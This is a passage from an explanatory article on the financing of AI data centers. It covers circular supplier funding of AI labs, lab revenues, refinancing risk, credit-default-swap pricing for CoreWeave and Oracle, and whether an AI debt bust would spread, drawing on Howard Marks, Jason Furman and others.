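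Marks's own firm has a connection of this kind, because Nvidia is a backer of Brookfield's AI infrastructure fund. Some of Nvidia's money would return to it if the fund bought data centers full of Nvidia chips. Marks expected much of the fund to go into electric power instead, which would help Nvidia only indirectly, by letting its customers run more chips.

### Who pays the AI labs

The best reply to the charge of circularity is that AI labs now have many customers who are not their suppliers. Patel says that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $50 billion by mid-2026, with a gross margin above 70%, and that its cash flow was positive in the second quarter. According to 张, in *SemiAnalysis最新访谈：存储还有翻倍空间*, Patel cited his own firm as an example of a customer. The firm, which had about 90 employees, was spending less than $100,000 a year on AI in November 2025. By mid-2026 it was spending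 at an annual rate of $11 million, or about $120,000 per employee.

Few firms are likely to match that, and SemiAnalysis is not entirely outside the circle, since it sells research about AI and chips. Whether other heavy users are outside it also depends on where their money comes from. 许 reports that coding brings in more than 70% of the leading labs' revenue from APIs, the services that let other companies' software use their models. A bank that pays for coding help out of its profits is fully an outside customer, while a startup that pays with investors' money is one only as long as the investors keep funding it.

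Labs also subsidize some of their own customers. According to 许, a $200 monthly subscription could buy as much use as $8,000 to $12,000 spent through an API, and a lab loses money if subscribers use even 5–10% of that on average. Subscription revenue shows that people want the product at $200, but it is weak evidence of what they would pay if the price covered the cost. API sales are stronger evidence because their gross margins are above 85%, and the labs are trying to move heavy users to the API.

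Later figures from Anthropic were less favorable than Patel's. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company's third-quarter revenue had risen to $17 billion from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but that it had gone from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to expensive short-term contracts for computing power. It had also committed to spend about $895 billion in future years, equal to about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

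Revenue on this scale shows that the leading labs are not merely passing their suppliers' money back and forth, but it does not show that they can afford everything they have ordered. A lab earning revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate would take in $68 billion a year, which would cover less than 40% of the $175 billion in the OpenAI example even if it had no other costs. The labs need either several more years of very fast growth or continued outside funding, and their suppliers are among the most likely to provide it.

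### When suppliers' money pays the rent

Suppose a lab owes $100 million a year in rent on a data center. Its customer revenue leaves $80 million a year after other costs, and a chipmaker invests another $60 million. The lab then has $140 million to cover the rent, or 1.4 times what it owes, compared with 0.8 times without the chipmaker. If the chipmaker stops investing after a year, the lab has $40 million left over but falls $20 million short each year, so it can pay for only two more years of a lease that may have 14 left.

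A lender who looked only at the lab's record of paying rent would see nothing wrong in those three years. The chipmaker is also most likely to stop when demand for AI weakens, which is when the lab's income from customers would fall and the landlord would struggle to find another tenant.

A lender's risk also depends on the form of the supplier's support. Money that a chipmaker pays for shares in a lab never has to be repaid, so it gives the lab's landlord and the landlord's lenders some protection while it lasts. A vendor loan adds to the lab's debt, and if the chips secure it, the chipmaker can take them when the lab defaults. A guarantee like Nvidia's for CoreWeave gives the lender a second company to collect from, within the contract's limits. A lender needs to know how much of the rent the tenant could pay from outside revenue alone, and whether the supplier has promised to cover the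 rest for the full length of the loan. A chipmaker that has bought shares in the tenant usually hasn't promised this.

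## What lenders could lose if AI revenue disappoints

If AI labs can't earn enough from outside customers, and suppliers stop making up the difference, data centers will lose tenants. In the December 2025 memo, Marks describes a possible outcome in which companies build too many data centers, some of the buildings become unprofitable, and some of their owners go bankrupt. Lenders could then foreclose, taking over the buildings that secured their loans, and sell them for "pennies on the dollar" to new owners, who would profit once the industry stabilizes.

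### How a glut reaches the lender

Luria, whom Marks quotes, worries about competitors who cut rents and run at a loss to win market share, though Marks himself doesn't explain what would make a data center unprofitable. Suppose the $100 million data center from the earlier example, with $70 million of debt, earns $10 million a year after running costs, and its owners owe $7 million a year on the debt. When the lease ends, a glut of similar buildings cuts its income to $6 million a year, and the owners default. A buyer who wants a 15% return will pay $40 million for the building, so the owners lose their whole $30 million and the lenders lose $30 million of their $70 million.

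The new owner could accept a third less income and still earn 10% on what it paid. A neighbor that owes $7 million a year can't survive on that reduced income, so one cheap resale can push rents down further and cause more defaults. Marks calls this "creative destruction" because it lowers costs enough for later business to be profitable.

"Pennies on the dollar" implies a worse result than $40 million. If the building sold for $10 million, the lenders would recover 14% of their loan, well below the 40% that credit investors conventionally assume. A lender can avoid such a sale by keeping the building until rents recover, provided it can pay for the upkeep and its own investors don't want their money back. Otherwise, it will sell to a more patient investor, which could be Oaktree, a specialist in distressed debt.

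This sequence had not begun by late 2026, when rents for AI chips were still rising sharply. In 金融界's *霍华德·马克斯谈美股回调* (2026), a Chinese transcript of his October 30 CNBC interview, Marks describes demand for computing as very strong and guesses that the AI cycle is in about the third inning of nine. That leaves time for revenue to grow, but also for companies to build too much.

### Why a technology can succeed while its lenders lose

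Marks uses the term "Minsky moment" for the point when a correction destroys the value of unwise commitments made during the boom. It is named after the economist Hyman Minsky, who argued that long periods of good results encourage riskier borrowing. Minsky sorted borrowers by how they could repay. The safest can pay both interest and principal from their income. "Speculative" borrowers can pay the interest but need a new loan when the old one comes due. "Ponzi" borrowers can't cover even the interest, so they depend on borrowing more or selling assets at a higher price.

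Kedrosky places the Minsky moment earlier, when lenders run out of good projects. The technology writer Azeem Azhar, who relayed this view in October 2025, saw signs of it in lenders' easier terms and in hyperscalers' spending, which was growing faster than their revenue. These signs suggest lending had become less careful, but a boom can continue for years after that.

Marks also draws on the economist Carlota Perez, who found that speculators in earlier technological revolutions lost money funding infrastructure that later businesses needed. Some writers therefore distinguish useful bubbles, such as railroads, from useless ones, such as subprime mortgages. Marks accepts the distinction but points out that investors lose their wealth in both. He quotes Warren Buffett's observation that only three of about 2,000 American car companies survived, although the car was perhaps the most important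 invention of its half-century.

A lender can lose money even if the building it financed is useful. In the example, the data center works as well after foreclosure as before, and tenants benefit from the lower rent. The lenders lose because they based their loan on the original cost, and repayments began before there was enough demand.

That schedule could be much too short for AI. In *AI Hurtles Ahead* (February 2026), Marks returned to the younger technology experts he had consulted for the December memo. According to EconoTimes' *Howard Marks Says AI Infrastructure Payoff May Take About 10 Years* (2026), he argued that investors may need about a decade to judge whether infrastructure spending can earn enough profit to justify its cost. That would be around 2036, but Meta can first leave its lease in 2033 if Hyperion opens on time, and the loans that worry Moody's come due between 2027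 and 2029.

### How much AI companies have borrowed

The November 2026 memo, as summarized in Chinese by 网易, cites Goldman Sachs in reporting that companies worldwide had issued nearly $600 billion of AI-related debt in the year to date. About $400 billion of it was US investment-grade debt, more than a fifth of all new debt issued in that market. AI-related bonds had reached about 12% of Bloomberg's index of investment-grade corporate bonds in dollars.

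Anyone who owns a fund that tracks this index is therefore an AI lender, but AI bonds make up only 12% of the index. If they all lost 14% of their value, as a 30-year bond does when its yield rises by one percentage point, the index would lose about 1.7%. The same investors may have much more exposure to AI through their stock funds. Marks cites JPMorgan's estimate that AI-related companies produced about two-thirds of the S&P 500's price gains since January 2024, and he warns that AI is now a shared risk across whole portfolios.

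Marks estimates that AI may need an average of $1 trillion of new capital a year, much of it from debt. Other figures make this plausible. Van Nieuwerburgh projects $10.3 trillion of US investment between 2025 and 2032, or about $1.3 trillion a year. That would average 3.6% of GDP, a larger share than in the American booms in canals, railroads, electricity, highways or telecommunications. He expects the capital spending of the five largest hyperscalers to exceed $800 billion in 2026 and surpass their operating cash flow for the first time.

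According to *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (Furman, 2026), the five biggest spenders put about half of the cash from their businesses into capital spending in 2024, and 95% over the four quarters before the November 2026 article. New borrowing paid for about 9% of their capital spending in 2024 and about a third in the year to mid-2026.

### Higher interest rates for other borrowers

Marks worries that hyperscalers will borrow at almost any interest rate, raising rates for everyone else, including governments. A company that expects a 20% return from a data center will build it whether it borrows at 5% or 7%. A manufacturer that expects a 6% return from a new factory will borrow at 5% but not at 7%. If both compete for the same savings, the rate can rise until the manufacturer decides not to build.

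A government can't easily postpone pensions or defense, so it mostly pays the higher rate. Each extra tenth of a percentage point costs it $1 billion a year on every $1 trillion it borrows. Higher rates also hurt smaller AI companies, because they need new loans and have weaker credit than Meta or Alphabet.

It is hard to tell how much of this had happened by late 2026. In August, the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, with Apollo's chief economist Torsten Sløk, linked the size of AI financing to Treasury yields, which were near their highest levels since before the 2008 crisis. But inflation was also pushing yields up. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) reports that a high inflation figure briefly took the 10-year Treasury yield above 5.30% on October 14. Longer-term yields fell back the same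 day, apparently because investors worried about AI were buying government bonds for safety. A bust could therefore lower government borrowing costs that AI borrowing may have raised during the boom.

### What the market signals of 2026 meant

Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico shows how loans for a data center can lose value before it opens. The project is central to Oracle's $300 billion contract to supply OpenAI with computing power. Banks lent the project $18 billion, and Oracle is to be the tenant. By September 18, banks were privately quoting the loans at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar because of local opposition, according to 钛媒体's *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压*. Healthy loans usually trade close to 100 cents, so lenders would lose about $1.8 billion if they sold all the loans at the quoted prices.

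A week later, Salas (2026), in *Oracle cites 'force majeure' on Project Jupiter seeking protection from loan debt*, reported that Oracle had invoked force majeure, a contract clause that can excuse a company from obligations it can't meet because of events beyond its control. If such a claim succeeds, the lenders can't count on the tenant's rent as planned, however good the tenant's credit is. Ehsan (2026), in *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million*, reported that in November an unidentified seller offered about $500 million of data-center loans, including part of the debt on a site where Oracle had given a force majeure notice.

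CoreWeave's bonds fell much further. One of its five-year bonds had lost 16% of its price since July, raising the yield from 10% to 15%, according to *The Economist*, as quoted in Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026). Investors can insure against a default with a credit-default swap, in which the seller covers the lender's loss in exchange for a yearly premium. In October the premium on CoreWeave's debt reached about 1,200 basis points, or 12% a year, according to Reuters, as quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026). Furman puts the premium for Oracle at about 3%, roughly four times the level a year earlier.

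If lenders lose 60% of their money in a default, a 12% premium just covers their expected losses when the chance of default is 20% a year. The same calculation gives these results for both companies.

| Insurance against default by | Yearly premium | Break-even chance of default in one year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, autumn 2026 | 12% | 20% | 67% |
| Oracle, November 2026 | 3% | 5% | 23% |
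| Oracle, a year earlier | about 0.75% | 1.25% | 6% |

The CoreWeave result is close to *The Economist*'s figure of more than 60%. These figures probably overstate the true chances, because sellers of insurance want a profit for taking the risk. But the rise in Oracle's premium is hard to dismiss, since Oracle is one of the hyperscalers whose rent payments are supposed to make data-center loans safe.

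None of these reports describes a missed payment. Investors who bought CoreWeave's bonds at full price and sold in October lost money, but those who kept them were still owed the same interest and principal. The company's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that the market sometimes misunderstands a new type of technology company and acts irrationally. Phillips and Peck found no clear cause for that day's fall and noted that markets often overreact.

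A lower bond price can still contribute to a default later. CoreWeave's existing bonds pay a fixed rate, so a 15% market yield doesn't raise the company's interest costs until it borrows again. This is why Moody's warning about loans due in 2027–29 matters. If a data center earns $9 million a year and has a $100 million loan at 7%, it can pay the $7 million of annual interest. Suppose that when the loan comes due, new lenders want 10% and require income of at least 1.2 times the interest. They will lend only $75 million. The owner must find the other $25 million or default, even if the tenant has never missed a payment. In Minsky's terms, the owner is a speculative borrower.

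### Whether losses would spread

In his December 2026 article, Schmedders, a finance professor at IMD Business School, argues that AI investments look more varied than they are. Meta's second vehicle, Sopaipilla, raised about $12.5 billion for a campus in El Paso. Funds run by BlackRock own 80% of it. The campus and Hyperion are in different states and have different majority owners, but S&P's negative outlook on Meta extended to the debt of both. CoreWeave got about two-thirds of its 2025 revenue from Microsoft.

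In Schmedders's scenario, investors could mark down stocks, bonds and private loans at the same time if Meta or Microsoft planned to build less, even if no large customer defaulted. Lenders might then refuse to finance new projects or replace old loans, which would turn a slowdown in AI spending into a more serious downturn. The European Central Bank gave a similar warning in November.

Some of Marks's evidence is weaker than it first appears. He cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that AI revenue through 2030 will fall $4.9 trillion short of what data-center owners need to cover their costs and earn a decent return. But shareholders could earn a poor return while every loan is repaid, so the projection isn't a forecast of lenders' losses. He also notes that a Fidelity fund owned CoreWeave bonds with a face value of about $40 million. They made up about 1.6% of its portfolio,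 so even a total loss would do the fund little harm.

Private credit, or loans made by investment funds and insurers rather than by banks or through public bond markets, is harder to assess because the loans seldom trade. Losses on them may become visible later than losses on CoreWeave's bonds. The investment firm Carlyle estimates that private credit could supply about $1 trillion for AI infrastructure, according to Slashdot. Carlyle recommends that lenders limit the share of their lending that goes to AI now, before construction speeds up further, and compares the risk to that of earlier lending to software companies. Carlyle's own funds have lent to CoreWeave, so it has a reason to recommend limits rather than avoiding the sector.

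Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former adviser to President Obama, accepts that investors could lose a lot of money but thinks a repeat of 2008 is unlikely. In his account, the fall in house prices became a financial crisis because banks and dealers had turned mortgages into securities that everyone considered safe and used those securities as collateral for overnight loans. Some of the firms holding the risky assets had borrowed 30 to 40 times their own capital. When lenders lost confidence, those firms had to repay at once.

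The funds that make many private loans today have about $1 of debt for every $1 of equity, and their debts come due closer to the time when the loans they make are due. Such a fund can lose half the value of its assets before its own lenders lose anything, while a fall of just over 3% in asset value wipes out a firm whose assets are 30 times its equity.

Households and banks are also stronger. Household debt has fallen from about 98% of GDP at its 2008 peak to 66%, and debt payments have dropped from 16% of income to 11%. Large banks have capital of about 13%, according to a table in Furman's article. The table also shows some measures that are worse than in 2007, including business debt, uninsured bank deposits and the value of the stock market, which is 286% of GDP. These matter more for AI than household debt does, because this time companies are doing the borrowing and a fall in AI stocks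 would affect much of the market.

Furman and Schmedders disagree less than their headlines suggest. Furman's evidence concerns whether losses would bring down heavily indebted lenders, as in 2008. Schmedders worries mainly about lenders that survive but stop lending. A fund with little debt might survive an AI bust and still refuse to refinance a loan in 2028. AI investment drives much of US economic growth (Peck, 2026, *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*), so such refusals could cause a recession if companies cut their building plans at the same time.

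### Whether worry has tightened loan terms

Furman considers lenders' nervousness the most reassuring feature of the market, because financial crises start with assets that people wrongly believe are safe. Marks argued similarly in an October 2026 Bloomberg interview. According to Wallstreetcn, he did not think the market was in a true bubble yet, because bubbles require investors to be oblivious to risk. He reasoned that if enough people are asking whether something is a bubble, they will probably act with some restraint. He did see a fear of missing out, and he found the evidence on recklessness mixed. In the CNBC interview, he said occasional setbacks are healthy because the worst bubbles form when people believe nothing can fail.

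But people can worry about a bubble and still lend into it. Luria's concerns in the December memo include employees of lending firms who are rewarded for making loans and bear none of the long-term consequences. So the argument depends on whether lenders have changed what they demand, and that varies by borrower.

Lenders have become stricter with CoreWeave. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that investors thought CoreWeave probably could not sell more unsecured bonds at October's yields. It could still borrow against customer contracts, but two of its loan documents limit that borrowing to 90 cents per dollar of contract with an investment-grade customer and 75 cents with anyone else, including the leading AI labs. Company filings showed that CoreWeave's cost of capital was rising, although Nvidia's chief executive said that week that it was falling.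 CoreWeave had priced two kinds of loan twice since the spring, and both became more expensive.

A higher interest rate pays lenders for taking more risk, but it also uses up the borrower's cash and can make default more likely. A 75-cent limit on borrowing gives lenders a margin of safety without adding to the borrower's costs, though the company still has to pay for power and interest from the contract's revenue. There is good evidence that CoreWeave's rates have risen. The borrowing limits show that lenders have some discipline, but without earlier limits for comparison, we can't tell whether they have become more disciplined.

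Investors seem much less worried about the strongest borrowers. They placed heavy orders for Meta's euro bonds only a month after CoreWeave's bonds fell. In the CNBC interview, Marks said that companies with a clear ability to repay generally offered lower returns, and that their bonds still carried some technological risk and were not cheap enough to buy indiscriminately. By Furman's reasoning, these bonds deserve more attention than CoreWeave's because they are the AI debt that investors are most likely to consider safe. They would be most dangerous if investors had borrowed heavily to buy them, but Furman finds little such borrowing.

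Stricter terms also don't protect lenders on loans they have already made. Beignet's bondholders accepted a thin margin of safety in 2025, and they can't ask for a larger one now. The owners of data centers with loans due in 2027–29 will have to meet whatever terms lenders demand then.
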